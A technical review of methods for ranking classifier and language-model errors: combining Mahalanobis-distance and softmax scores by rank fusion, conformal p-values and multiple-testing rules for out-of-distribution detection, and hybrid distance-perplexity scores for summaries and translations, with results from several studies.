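Rank fusion mostly does not beat its components in text classification. If the hybrid's five results are treated as independent of its better component's five, the ELECTRA gain is about four standard errors on SST-5 and a little over two on 20 News Groups. The BERT gain on 20 News Groups is about 1.7 standard errors. Each of the other nine gains is smaller than one standard error.

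This comparison is probably too strict, because all three scores come from the same five networks. A network with poor embeddings or noisy probabilities will tend to have a poor hybrid score too, so the difference between the scores may vary less than the scores themselves. Comparing the scores within each network would show whether it does, but the result tables give only means and standard deviations. Fusion also produced small gains in twelve of sixteen comparisons, which is some evidence that it helps on average, even if few of the gains are convincing alone.

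Results from a single training run on ToxiGen can be misleading. MD beats softmax on average over the five ELECTRA networks. But in the paper's plot of performance against fusion weight, which apparently covers only one network, MD does worse than softmax, and the hybrid beats MD by 10.6%, more than twice its average gain over MD.

The gain on SST-5, a dataset of sentences labeled with five grades of sentiment, is the clearest statistically but has little practical value. With about 1,100 test sentences, the areas correspond to an average selective risk of 40.5% for softmax and 39.4% for the hybrid. ELECTRA misclassified about 41.5% of validation sentences without abstaining, so neither score does much better than abstaining at random. The gain also depends on which confidence score is used. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced softmax uncertainty with entropy, the hybrid's area rose from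 434 to 444, compared with 449 for entropy alone. On the other datasets, the two confidence scores gave nearly the same results.

### What does tuning contribute?

Softmax uncertainty and MD have no settings to tune once the network is trained. HUQ has three, which Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned separately for every dataset and seed. An operator with the same labelled validation examples could instead use them to pick the better single score. The relevant comparison is therefore between HUQ and the better component, even though this looks stricter than comparing HUQ with softmax or MD alone.

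The search includes fusion weights of $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, which reproduce the rankings of MD and softmax exactly when there is no familiar region. A well-tuned hybrid should therefore rarely do much worse than either. This held across the sixteen pairs of network and dataset, where the hybrid's mean area was never more than 1.5% above that of its better component. Always using softmax would have more than doubled the area on ParaDetox with either network, and always using MD would have raised it by 33% on Amazon with ELECTRA.

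So most of HUQ's advantage over a fixed choice of score comes from avoiding the wrong one. Choosing between the two scores on validation data would capture much of that advantage. Fusion's intermediate weights add a further gain, which is large on 20 News Groups and small or absent elsewhere. According to the paper's plots, a weight strictly between 0 and 1 was best on every dataset except ImplicitHate, and the validation search usually chose a weight close to the best one for the test set.

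These results don't support using the same weight everywhere. On Amazon, for example, equal weights would base half of the score on a distance signal that is much worse than softmax at ranking errors.

### Why is RDE harder to improve on?

Fusion helps less with Robust Density Estimation (RDE), the distance score that compresses the embeddings and fits each class separately. The hybrid of RDE and softmax beat both components on only four of the eight datasets with ELECTRA, and on six with BERT. On ToxiGen with ELECTRA, RDE alone scored 63.2 and the hybrid 63.4. On ParaDetox with BERT, both scored 8.55.

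RDE alone beat the MD hybrid on ParaDetox and ToxiGen with both networks, and on Jigsaw with ELECTRA. Replacing MD with RDE helped these toxicity classifiers slightly more than adding softmax to MD.

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that RDE's separate class covariances could capture some of the ambiguity that softmax would otherwise supply, and a small example shows how. Suppose the harmless class is centred at (0, 0), with variance 7 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the toxic class is centred at (6, 0), with variances 1 and 7. If both classes are equally common, a comment at (4.35, 0) is equally likely to be harmless or toxic. Its squared distance to either centre is 2.7 when each class has its own covariance. With the shared covariance that MD uses, which has variance 4 along both axes, its squared distance to the toxic centre is only 0.7. On both measures, comments from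 either class have an average squared distance of 2 to their own centre, so this ambiguous comment appears unusually typical under MD but somewhat unusual under class-specific distances.

This can't be the whole explanation, because DDU also fits a separate covariance for each class, and fusing it with softmax lowered the mean area on all eight datasets with ELECTRA. On ToxiGen, for example, DDU scored 76.3, softmax 71.0 and the hybrid 63.9. RDE's compression step and its resistance to outliers probably matter as well.

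The hybrid sometimes improves on RDE. On 20 News Groups with ELECTRA, RDE scored 432, almost the same as softmax, and the hybrid scored 366, 15% lower. On Amazon, RDE did far worse than softmax, at 5,759 against 3,529, and the hybrid was level with softmax.

### Do the gains carry over to medical texts?

In February 2025, several of the same researchers tested hybrids on medical texts in the study that introduced HUQ-2. The tasks included predicting whether a hospital patient would die, assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records, choosing a diagnosis for an outpatient visit, and detecting depression or anxiety from people's writing. The researchers reported the normalised area, for which higher is better.

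On outpatient diagnoses, HUQ with RDE reached 0.47, against 0.40 for softmax and 0.17 for RDE. The hybrid closed about an eighth of the gap between softmax and a perfect ordering. This is more surprising than the 20 News Groups result, because RDE was much weaker than softmax and combining the two still helped. It also shows that RDE's strength on the toxicity datasets doesn't carry over to every kind of text.

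On medical codes, HUQ-2 with DDU reached 0.34 and MD reached 0.26. MD isn't a component of that hybrid, so the gap reflects both fusion and the use of a different distance score.

MD alone did best on two anxiety datasets, although with wide error bars. Tuning a hybrid is difficult on small datasets because they contain few errors from which to choose a weight. Softmax can also rank errors worse than chance on them, as it did on the picture descriptions labelled for anxiety. Giving such a ranking any positive weight would usually make the hybrid worse.

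### An outside test on sentence difficulty

Khallaf and Sharoff didn't develop HUQ, but three of its developers commented on their drafts. Their March 2026 study of sentence difficulty used a multilingual version of BERT and about 950 to 1,750 labelled sentences in each of five languages. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, and repeated this five times. Their hybrid is a plain weighted sum of the MD and softmax ranks, without HUQ's special treatment of familiar inputs.

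The hybrid ordered errors better than softmax. Its normalised area was 0.39 against softmax's 0.35 in Arabic, 0.47 against 0.31 in English, 0.63 against 0.26 in French and 0.31 against 0.23 in Hindi. Its advantage over MD is much less clear. The AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions was 0.67 for both in Arabic, and 0.73 for the hybrid against 0.72 for MD in English.

Even the large French difference is uncertain. Softmax's normalised area averaged 0.26 over the five test portions, with a standard deviation of 0.365. In the paper's paired tests, neither softmax nor the hybrid, which averaged 0.63, differed significantly from the best score. Each French test portion has only about 235 sentences, and the classifier gets about 12% of them wrong. Moving one error from the lowest confidence rank to the highest would lower the normalised area by about 0.22, so one or two badly labelled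 sentences could account for most of the gap.

Results at realistic rejection rates are closer still. The next table shows how many percentage points the macro F1 score gained when the system rejected its 5% or 10% most uncertain sentences:

| Language | Softmax, 5% | MD, 5% | Hybrid, 5% | Softmax, 10% | MD, 10% | Hybrid, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.63 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 3.05 |
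| English | 1.86 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 3.18 | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| French | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.02 | 3.00 | 3.42 | 3.24 |
| Hindi | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.91 | 2.07 | 2.38 |
| Russian | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.72 | 3.82 | 4.18 | 4.18 |

The hybrid beats both components in Arabic and Hindi at 5%, but only in Hindi at 10%. Elsewhere it usually falls between them. Its largest lead over the better component at 5% is 0.29 points, in Hindi. Its gain there varied by 1.16 points between test portions.

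In French, the hybrid scores far better than softmax by area but no better by F1 after rejecting 5% of sentences. The area heavily weights errors among the most confident predictions, which a system that rejects 5% of its inputs will answer anyway. If distance mainly helps by moving a few confident errors down the confidence ranking, it will be more useful to an operator who automates only the safest decisions than to one who answers nearly everything. The gains in HUQ's 2023 tables could partly come from the same effect, since those tables report the area under the whole curve.

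Khallaf and Sharoff conclude that MD is the most consistent choice overall, that the hybrid ranks errors well but is poorly calibrated, and that softmax remains competitive without extra computation. The case for MD over the hybrid is weaker than this suggests because it rests on an average over many metrics. Three of these measure calibration, and the hybrid scores badly on them mainly because it turns ranks into confidences.

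The average also seems to penalise the hybrid for good ordering. Khallaf and Sharoff count a high raw area as bad, but their raw areas look like areas under an accuracy curve, where higher is better. If so, the hybrid's raw area of 0.95 in French implies a normalised area of 0.63, which is the value they report.

### When the distance signal is weak

Independent tests of rank fusion in text classification are still rare. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) evaluates MD as one of several separate scores, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* applies a rank average to generated answers instead of class labels. Comparing the components alone can still show how much a distance score can contribute.

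In *AdUE*, Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025) compared softmax with MD on five datasets, including 20 News Groups, SST-5 and ToxiGen. They trained four language models five times each with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. With ELECTRA and RoBERTa, softmax had a higher AUROC for errors than MD in seven of the ten model-dataset pairs. With LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which have about 7 billion parameters each, softmax's AUROC was higher in all ten. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, while MD's ranged from 0.51 to 0.61, not far above chance.

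A likely reason MD trailed softmax on both large models is that its covariance is hard to estimate. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so MD requires estimating about 8.4 million covariance entries, and SST-5 has only about 8,500 training sentences. A relative version of MD beat plain MD in every case on both models but still always trailed softmax.

In the 2023 experiments with ELECTRA, HUQ's largest gain was on 20 News Groups, where softmax and MD performed equally well on their own. When ELECTRA was trained with LoRA, softmax had an AUROC of 0.83 on this dataset and MD only 0.74. Changing how the network is trained can therefore remove the similarity in performance that seemed to make fusion worthwhile. In the 2023 experiments, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the whole network and constrained its classification layer with spectral normalization, which can help distance scores.

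Labelled errors can also improve the confidence score directly. Zabolotnyi and colleagues retrained a copy of the classification layer to predict whether the classifier was wrong, while keeping its output close to the original softmax uncertainty. This raised AUROC by 0 to 2.2 percentage points over plain softmax, without using distance. The method needs only training examples, though a network that has nearly memorised its training set makes few errors there to learn from.

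In the three studies of hybrids, the fused score usually stays close to the better of its components and sometimes beats it by a useful margin. The clearest gains come from the two studies by HUQ's developers, who tuned the method for each dataset. In the outside study, the hybrid clearly improved on softmax only in the area under the curve, and improved little or not at all on MD. An operator with labelled validation data should include each single score in the weight search, and should choose an intermediate weight only if it still performs better after retraining the network with several seeds.

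## Can several scores be combined with a guaranteed false-alarm rate?

Rank fusion puts distance and softmax uncertainty on a common scale, but it doesn't tell an operator how many ordinary comments a given threshold will send to moderators. A *conformal p-value* does. It needs a calibration set of $n$ held-out in-domain inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the score. For a new input $x$ and a score $g$ that is high for suspicious inputs,

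$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : g(x_i) \ge g(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The p-value is the new comment's rank by distance from the training data, counted from the farthest, divided by the total number of comments. If four of 999 calibration comments lie at least as far from the training data as the new comment, it ranks fifth out of 1,000, so $p = 5/1000 = 0.005$.

Now suppose the new comment is in-domain, from the same source as the calibration comments. The 1,000 scores are then *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new comment is as likely to come 1st as 2nd or 700th, so its chance of being in the top 50 is 50 in 1,000. A system that rejects whenever $p \le 0.05$ therefore has a *false-alarm rate*, the share of in-domain inputs it rejects, of 5%. (Ties can only raise $p$, so they can only lower this rate.)

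This argument does not depend on the quality of the score. Random scores would give the same guarantee but catch only 5% of shifted inputs.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that an operator has only one set. With 999 calibration comments, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across sets. An operator with an unlucky set could have a rate of 6.4% for as long as they use it.

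### Two problems called multiple testing

Statisticians use the term "multiple testing" both for testing many inputs with one score, as when a platform computes a distance p-value for each of 1,000 comments, and for testing one input with several scores, as when it computes a distance p-value and a softmax p-value for the same comment. Similar formulas appear in both problems, but the p-values depend on one another for different reasons.

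With many inputs, a fixed threshold can produce mostly false alarms. If 20 of the 1,000 comments are shifted, rejecting at $p \le 0.05$ flags about 49 in-domain comments and at most 20 shifted ones. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged inputs that are in-domain. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m = 1{,}000$, it flags at least 20 comments if 20 have p-values of at most 0.002.

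All of these p-values use the same calibration set, so they are slightly dependent. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two is only $1/(n+2)$ and that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate. But these small correlations add up when a test pools the p-values from a whole batch to decide whether it contains any shifted inputs. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

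Recent work also uses what an operator knows about where shifted inputs are likely to occur. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, divide each p-value by a weight that is larger for, say, comments posted during a breaking news event. The weighted values are no longer valid p-values, so the method calibrates a second time:

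1. Pair each test comment with a held-out in-domain comment, its mirror, and give both the same weight.
2. For any cutoff, count the test comments below it that have a smaller weighted value than their mirrors, and the mirrors below it that have a smaller value than their test comments.
3. Estimate the false discovery rate as one plus the number of winning mirrors, divided by the number of winning test comments.

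If the test comment is in-domain, it and its mirror are equally likely to win, so the number of winning mirrors is roughly the number of in-domain comments the system would flag. With 100 winning test comments and four winning mirrors, the estimate is 5%. The method needs a mirror set as large as the batch. It uses the time or source of a comment and doesn't combine distance with confidence.

### Combining two p-values for one comment

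A hybrid score raises the other problem, which is how to combine several scores for one input. Suppose a comment has a p-value of 0.005 for distance and 0.30 for softmax uncertainty, so it is very unfamiliar but the classifier is only slightly less confident than usual. There are three simple ways to combine the two values.

*Bonferroni's method* multiplies the smaller p-value by the number of scores, which gives 0.010. It is valid no matter how the scores depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of two p-values falls below $\alpha/2$ can't exceed $\alpha/2 + \alpha/2$.

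Fisher's method multiplies the two p-values, giving $t = 0.005 \times 0.30 = 0.0015$. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the chance of a product this small or smaller is $t(1-\ln t)$, or about 0.011.

The third way is to add the p-values. The chance that two independent uniform numbers sum to at most $s = 0.305$ is $s^2/2$, or 0.047.

| Distance p-value | Softmax p-value | Bonferroni | Fisher | Sum |
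|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.18 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

The sum dilutes a single strong signal. If the softmax p-value is 0.30, the combined p-value can't fall below 0.045, even for a comment infinitely far from the training data. HUQ's weighted ranks have the same weakness, since with equal weights they order inputs the same way as this sum. But the sum does best in the last row, where both signals are moderately suspicious and Bonferroni's method gives an unremarkable result.

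*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how adding scores can dilute the signal, using two independent scores that are normally distributed for in-domain inputs. Suppose shifted inputs raise one score by a standard deviation and lower the other by the same amount, as when an unfamiliar comment gets an unusually confident label. The sum's distribution doesn't change, so a test based on it catches only 5% of shifted inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Benjamini–Hochberg on the two p-values catches about 17%. If shift raises both scores by a standard deviation, the sum catches 41% and Benjamini–Hochberg 32%. An operator who doesn't know how the scores will shift can't know which rule is better.

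### Scores from the same network are dependent

The figures for Fisher's method and the sum assume independent p-values, but a network computes distance and softmax uncertainty from the same embedding. A garbled comment may be both far from the training data and hard to label. A comment far beyond the toxic class, on the side away from the harmless class, is also far from the training data but gets a very confident label. The dependence can therefore be positive or negative, and a larger calibration set doesn't remove it.

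In the extreme case where the two p-values are always equal, a nominal 5% threshold flags 9.3% of in-domain inputs with Fisher's method and 15.8% with the sum. Bonferroni's method flags 2.5%, which is within the 5% limit but stricter than necessary.

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, try to get independent p-values for Fisher's method by applying several randomly chosen transformations to a time series, such as reversing it. Choosing the transformations independently doesn't guarantee that the p-values are independent, since they all come from the same series.

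Some corrections hold under any dependence between the p-values. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses several that Vovk and Wang derived, including twice the arithmetic mean of the p-values and $e$ times their geometric mean. Protecting against the worst possible dependence makes these averages much less likely to flag an input. For the comment with p-values of 0.005 and 0.30, they give 0.305 and 0.105, so neither would flag it at 5%.

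A simpler remedy is to calibrate the combined score itself. The operator computes ranks against one held-out set, combines them in any way, and then uses a second held-out set to compute a single conformal p-value for the result. The combination is a single score, so the exchangeability argument applies regardless of how its parts depend on each other. Magesh and colleagues mention earlier work by Haroush and colleagues that combines the layers of an image network into one score and calibrates that. This method requires some extra held-out data, but it gives HUQ, SIRC or any other hybrid a guaranteed false-alarm rate, so the guarantee is not a reason to prefer one hybrid over another.

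### Magesh's procedure

Magesh and colleagues apply a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg to the $K$ scores of a single input. They compute a conformal p-value for each score, sort them, and reject the input if, for any $j$, the $j$-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{\alpha j}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i}.$$

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a large enough calibration set provably gives a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets.

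With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 1$ and two scores, the system rejects an input if the smaller p-value is at most 0.0083 or if both are at most 0.0167. It would reject the comment with p-values of 0.005 and 0.30. For $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires about 960 calibration inputs. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.1 relaxes the thresholds to 0.015 and 0.030 but requires roughly 35,000 calibration inputs.

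For combining only distance and softmax scores, Bonferroni's method is nearly always the better choice. With the same allowance for an unlucky calibration set, it rejects an input when either p-value is at most 0.0125. Magesh's procedure rejects an input that Bonferroni's method would accept only if both p-values lie between 0.0125 and 0.0167. It is more useful with many scores. With eleven, it can reject an input that Bonferroni's method would accept when at least four of the scores are fairly extreme.

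Magesh and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers, with up to eleven scores per image. These were MD at several layers, the energy score computed from the logits, and a score based on correlations between hidden-layer values (Gram matrices). The table shows the percentage of shifted images detected at a 10% false-alarm rate by one network, a DenseNet trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

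| Scores | House numbers (SVHN) | ImageNet | LSUN | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 42.4 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 95.1 |
| MD, last hidden layer | 93.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| MD, four layers | 93.2 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| MD, four layers, with energy | 94.0 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| All nine scores | 94.6 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 |

The combination is much more reliable than the energy score, which misses more than half of the house numbers. But on the other three datasets, most of the gain over ordinary MD comes from using more layers. Adding the energy score to the four MD scores improves the result by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For networks trained on house numbers instead, adding it never helped and lowered the result by at most half a point.

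A simple majority vote over the same nine scores detected only 81% to 84% of the shifted images. Like the sum, it can miss an image when only one or two scores strongly indicate a shift.

### Tests on text

Few researchers have tried such combinations on text, and none of the studies below merges an embedding distance with the model's own confidence.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) comes closest. It uses Magesh's procedure to combine four scores that measure how much 20 sampled answers to the same question disagree. The calibration set contains only questions that the model answers acceptably at least 18 times out of 20, so a false alarm means rejecting a question the model can answer. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination caught the most failures for three of four language models on TriviaQA, a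 set of trivia questions. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, it was never the best, but it stayed within about 4.5 points of the best score. The individual scores were less dependable. For one model, word overlap between answers was the best score on CoQA, catching 73% of failures, but the worst on TriviaQA, catching 45%.

These results don't test the guarantee, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds to reach the 10% rate. They also acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration questions are too few for the theorem to give a strong guarantee.

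Gupta and colleagues merged three p-values from different layers of medical language models, each based on how many neurons they had to switch off before the model's answer changed. For an eye-care model given questions about COVID-19, the best single layer detected the shifted questions with an AUROC of 0.77. The arithmetic mean of the three p-values had an AUROC of 0.83, and Bonferroni's method had 0.67. (The correction factors don't affect AUROC.) This is the opposite of the result for images. Averaging works well when shift moves the p-values in the same direction, which probably tends to happen here because all three measure the same property at different depths.

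For a mental-health model, the false-alarm rate exceeded the guaranteed limit at some higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the calibration data didn't represent the training distribution well enough.

Other work on text calibrates a single score. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) does this to limit how often a detector labels human writing as machine-generated. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do it for services that should refuse out-of-scope requests, using a linear classifier on one hidden layer of the language model. Their results suggest that combining distance with softmax could help, though they didn't test a combination. On Llama-2 7B, MD detected shifted text much better than softmax when the service handled film-review sentiment (AUROC 0.999 against 0.636), but softmax did better on two tasks that involve recognising what a customer wants (0.890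 against 0.799, and 0.912 against 0.861). Their classifier beat both on all three tasks, helped by training examples of out-of-scope requests.

### A false-alarm bound is not an error bound

In most of these methods, the guarantee limits only how often the system flags in-domain inputs, not how many shifted inputs get through or how many of the system's answers are wrong.

A limit on false alarms can prevent the system from reaching a low error rate. Rejecting an in-domain input counts as a false alarm even if the classifier would have labelled it wrongly. Suppose a classifier errs on 11% of in-domain inputs and the false-alarm limit is 5%. Even if the system rejected only inputs that the classifier would get wrong, it would still answer 95 of every 100 in-domain inputs and get six of those wrong, a selective risk of 6.3%.

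Calibrating on questions the model answers correctly, as in the hallucination study, removes this conflict but doesn't control the share of accepted questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model correctly answers 3,000 of CoQA's 7,983 questions, which is within the range the study reports. A test with 10% false alarms that catches 71% of failures would accept 2,700 of these questions and about 1,450 that the model gets wrong, so about 35% of the accepted questions would be failures.

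### Controlling errors among the answers

Other conformal methods control errors directly, by limiting them either per input or per answer. SCoRE, the method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026), can guarantee either limit. The limit per input applies to the generalised risk, which counts errors as a share of all inputs. If that limit is 2% and the system answers only a tenth of its inputs, up to 20% of its answers can be wrong. The limit per answer applies to an average error over the accepted inputs in a batch, which approaches the selective risk as the batch grows. SCoRE also handles errors of varying size, such as how far a generated medical report departs from an expert's.

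Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, whereas the number of accepted errors can only rise. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that standard conformal risk control relies on a loss that changes in only one direction.

Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the error target on calibration data can still let the true error rate exceed that target. One published rule, LEC, requires the number of accepted errors plus one, divided by the number of accepted answers, to be at most the target $\alpha$. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this rule exceeds its target even though calibration and test data come from the same distribution. This happens because the measured error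 rate fluctuates as the threshold loosens, and the rule picks the last point at which it happens to be low enough.

Their fix starts from a strict threshold that the operator already knows is safe and lets the system search only slightly looser ones. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and at the safe threshold the system answers half of all questions with a 6% error rate. With 999 calibration questions, their less conservative rule lets the system search only the next 20 calibration scores, so coverage can rise from 50% to only about 52%.

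In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the coverage first and then calculate a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers. If a model gets 60% of questions right, and a threshold that lets it answer half of them keeps 70% of the right answers, the bound is about $0.7 \times 0.6 / 0.5 = 84\%$. But their proof uses the accuracy measured on the calibration set as if it were the true accuracy, so the bound is closer to an estimate than a strict guarantee.

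All these methods need labelled calibration data that resemble the inputs in deployment, including any shifted ones. Suppose an operator calibrates a classifier on in-domain comments to a selective risk of 5%. If a fifth of the comments it later answers are shifted, and it gets 30% of those wrong, its risk rises to 10%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee under shift. Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does not assume a fixed distribution and learns from partial feedback as inputs arrive.

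A false-alarm guarantee requires only that the calibration set resemble the in-domain inputs, so it holds whatever the shifted inputs look like. In the example with a 10% risk, a guarantee that a separate test rejects at most 5% of in-domain comments would still hold.

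## How are distances and likelihood combined for summaries and translations?

Ren and colleagues introduced hybrid scores for generated text in 2022. A toxicity classifier can measure an input's distance to the nearest class centre, but summaries have no class labels. Ren and colleagues instead measured how far an article lies from the training articles and how far the model's summary lies from the reference summaries paired with them. They then added one of these distances to perplexity.

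### Input distance, output distance and a background corpus

Their models are *encoder-decoders*. The encoder turns the input into one vector per token, and the decoder writes the output token by token, producing another vector each time. The distances come from these vectors:

1. Average the encoder's last-layer vectors over the input tokens to get the *input embedding*.
2. Average the decoder's last-layer vectors over the output tokens to get the *output embedding*.
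3. Fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training inputs and another to those of the reference outputs.
4. For a new text, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) from each of its two embeddings to the matching Gaussian.

An article can have a large MD for reasons unrelated to its source, such as a long list of names. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) corrects for this by subtracting the squared MD to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background corpus:

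$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}_{\text{train}}(z) - \text{MD}_{\text{background}}(z).$$

Suppose an odd BBC article has a squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of 1,150 to the BBC training data and 1,200 to general web text, while a CNN article has distances of 1,080 and 980. Plain MD ranks the BBC article as less familiar. Relative MD (RMD) subtracts the second distance from the first, giving −50 for the BBC article and +100 for the CNN article, so it correctly ranks the CNN article as less familiar.

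RMD also has a direct link to the density ratio in the ideal rejection rule. The log-density of a Gaussian is minus half the squared MD, plus a constant, so

$$\frac{p_{\text{background}}(z)}{p_{\text{train}}(z)} = \text{constant} \times e^{\text{RMD}(z)/2}.$$

If both Gaussians fit the data, ranking by RMD is therefore the same as ranking by a density ratio that uses web text in place of the unknown shifted inputs.

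For summaries, the background was C4, a large collection of English web pages. For translation, it was ParaCrawl, a collection of English–French sentence pairs from the web. To build the output background, Ren and colleagues ran their own model on these texts and fitted the Gaussian to what it wrote, so they needed no reference summaries for the web pages. The output background therefore also contains the kinds of bad output that the model produces on unfamiliar text.

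### What each signal detects

The summarizer was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Ren and colleagues fit the Gaussians to 10,000 BBC articles and 10,000 web pages. Of the test sets that differed from the BBC articles, the most similar were other news articles, from CNN/DailyMail and from Newsroom, which covers 38 publications. The least similar were personal stories from Reddit and two sets of conversations, including SAMSum. The translator was a smaller model trained on English–French data from WMT15, a translation contest. Its test sets included news, legal and medical texts, software manuals, film subtitles, the Koran and noisy Reddit comments.

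The AUROC for separating each shifted test set from in-domain texts was:

| Test set | Perplexity | Input RMD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Summaries: Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Summaries: SAMSum | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Translations: software (IT) | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
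| Translations: Koran | 0.657 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| Translations: medical | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Translations: law | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.355 |

Perplexity was below chance on CNN/DailyMail and on three of the four translation sets in the table. A model can be confident on an unfamiliar input because it falls back on something easy to write. For some CNN/DailyMail articles, PEGASUS wrote only "All images are copyrighted", presumably a stock phrase from its BBC training data. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, found that an English–German translator often copied French sentences unchanged. For one of these copies, the uncertainty from the model's probabilities was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the MD of the input was 0.97.

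RMD failed to flag legal texts as out-of-domain, but abstaining on them because they were labeled out-of-domain would have discarded good translations. Legal texts share more of their words with the training data than any other test set does, and the model translated them better than in-domain text (0.781 against 0.674 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality).

### Adding percentiles

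Ren and colleagues combined perplexity and relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) in two ways. The first adds their percentile ranks to get a hybrid score. A score with rank $R(x)$ among $N$ examples, counting from the least suspicious, has percentile $100\,R(x)/N$. This is rank fusion with equal weights, so there is nothing to tune.

Suppose that, among 400 summaries, summary A has the 60th lowest perplexity and the 320th lowest RMD. Its percentiles are 15 and 80, which sum to 95. Summary B ranks 240th on perplexity and 40th on RMD, so its percentiles are 60 and 10, which sum to 70. Ranking by perplexity alone would mean discarding B before A. Ranking by the sum means discarding A first, because it is unfamiliar even though the model is confident in it.

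The other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. It was fitted on a random 10% of the data, with quality measured by ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference summary) for summaries and BLEURT for translations.

They then compared each score with human ratings of the summaries, using Kendall's τ. The table reverses the signs of the uncertainty scores, so a higher value is always better. The NLI score comes from a separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary.

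| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |
| NLI score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

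On the pooled summaries, the sum beats both of its components and the NLI score, which takes much more compute. Within single datasets, it clearly beats both components only on CNN/DailyMail. It roughly matches perplexity on BBC articles and falls between its components on Reddit and SAMSum.

The CNN/DailyMail examples in the paper's appendix are consistent with this pattern. Of the three summaries with the most suspicious sums, two were the copyright notice, which the raters gave 1 out of 5. The three least suspicious summaries all got 4 out of 5, but each copies a sentence or a photo caption from the article almost word for word, so the sum partly rewards copying.

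For translation, the gain over perplexity is similar, although distance is the weaker component. COMET is a separate neural network trained on human judgments of translation quality. These are the values of τ with BLEURT:

| Score | In-domain | Koran | Software (IT) | Reddit comments | All ten sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.341 | 0.286 |
| Input RMD | 0.147 | −0.071 | −0.060 | 0.083 | 0.195 |
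| Sum, perplexity and input RMD | 0.321 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| Regression | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.367 | 0.352 |
| COMET | 0.184 | 0.359 | 0.174 | 0.414 | 0.336 |

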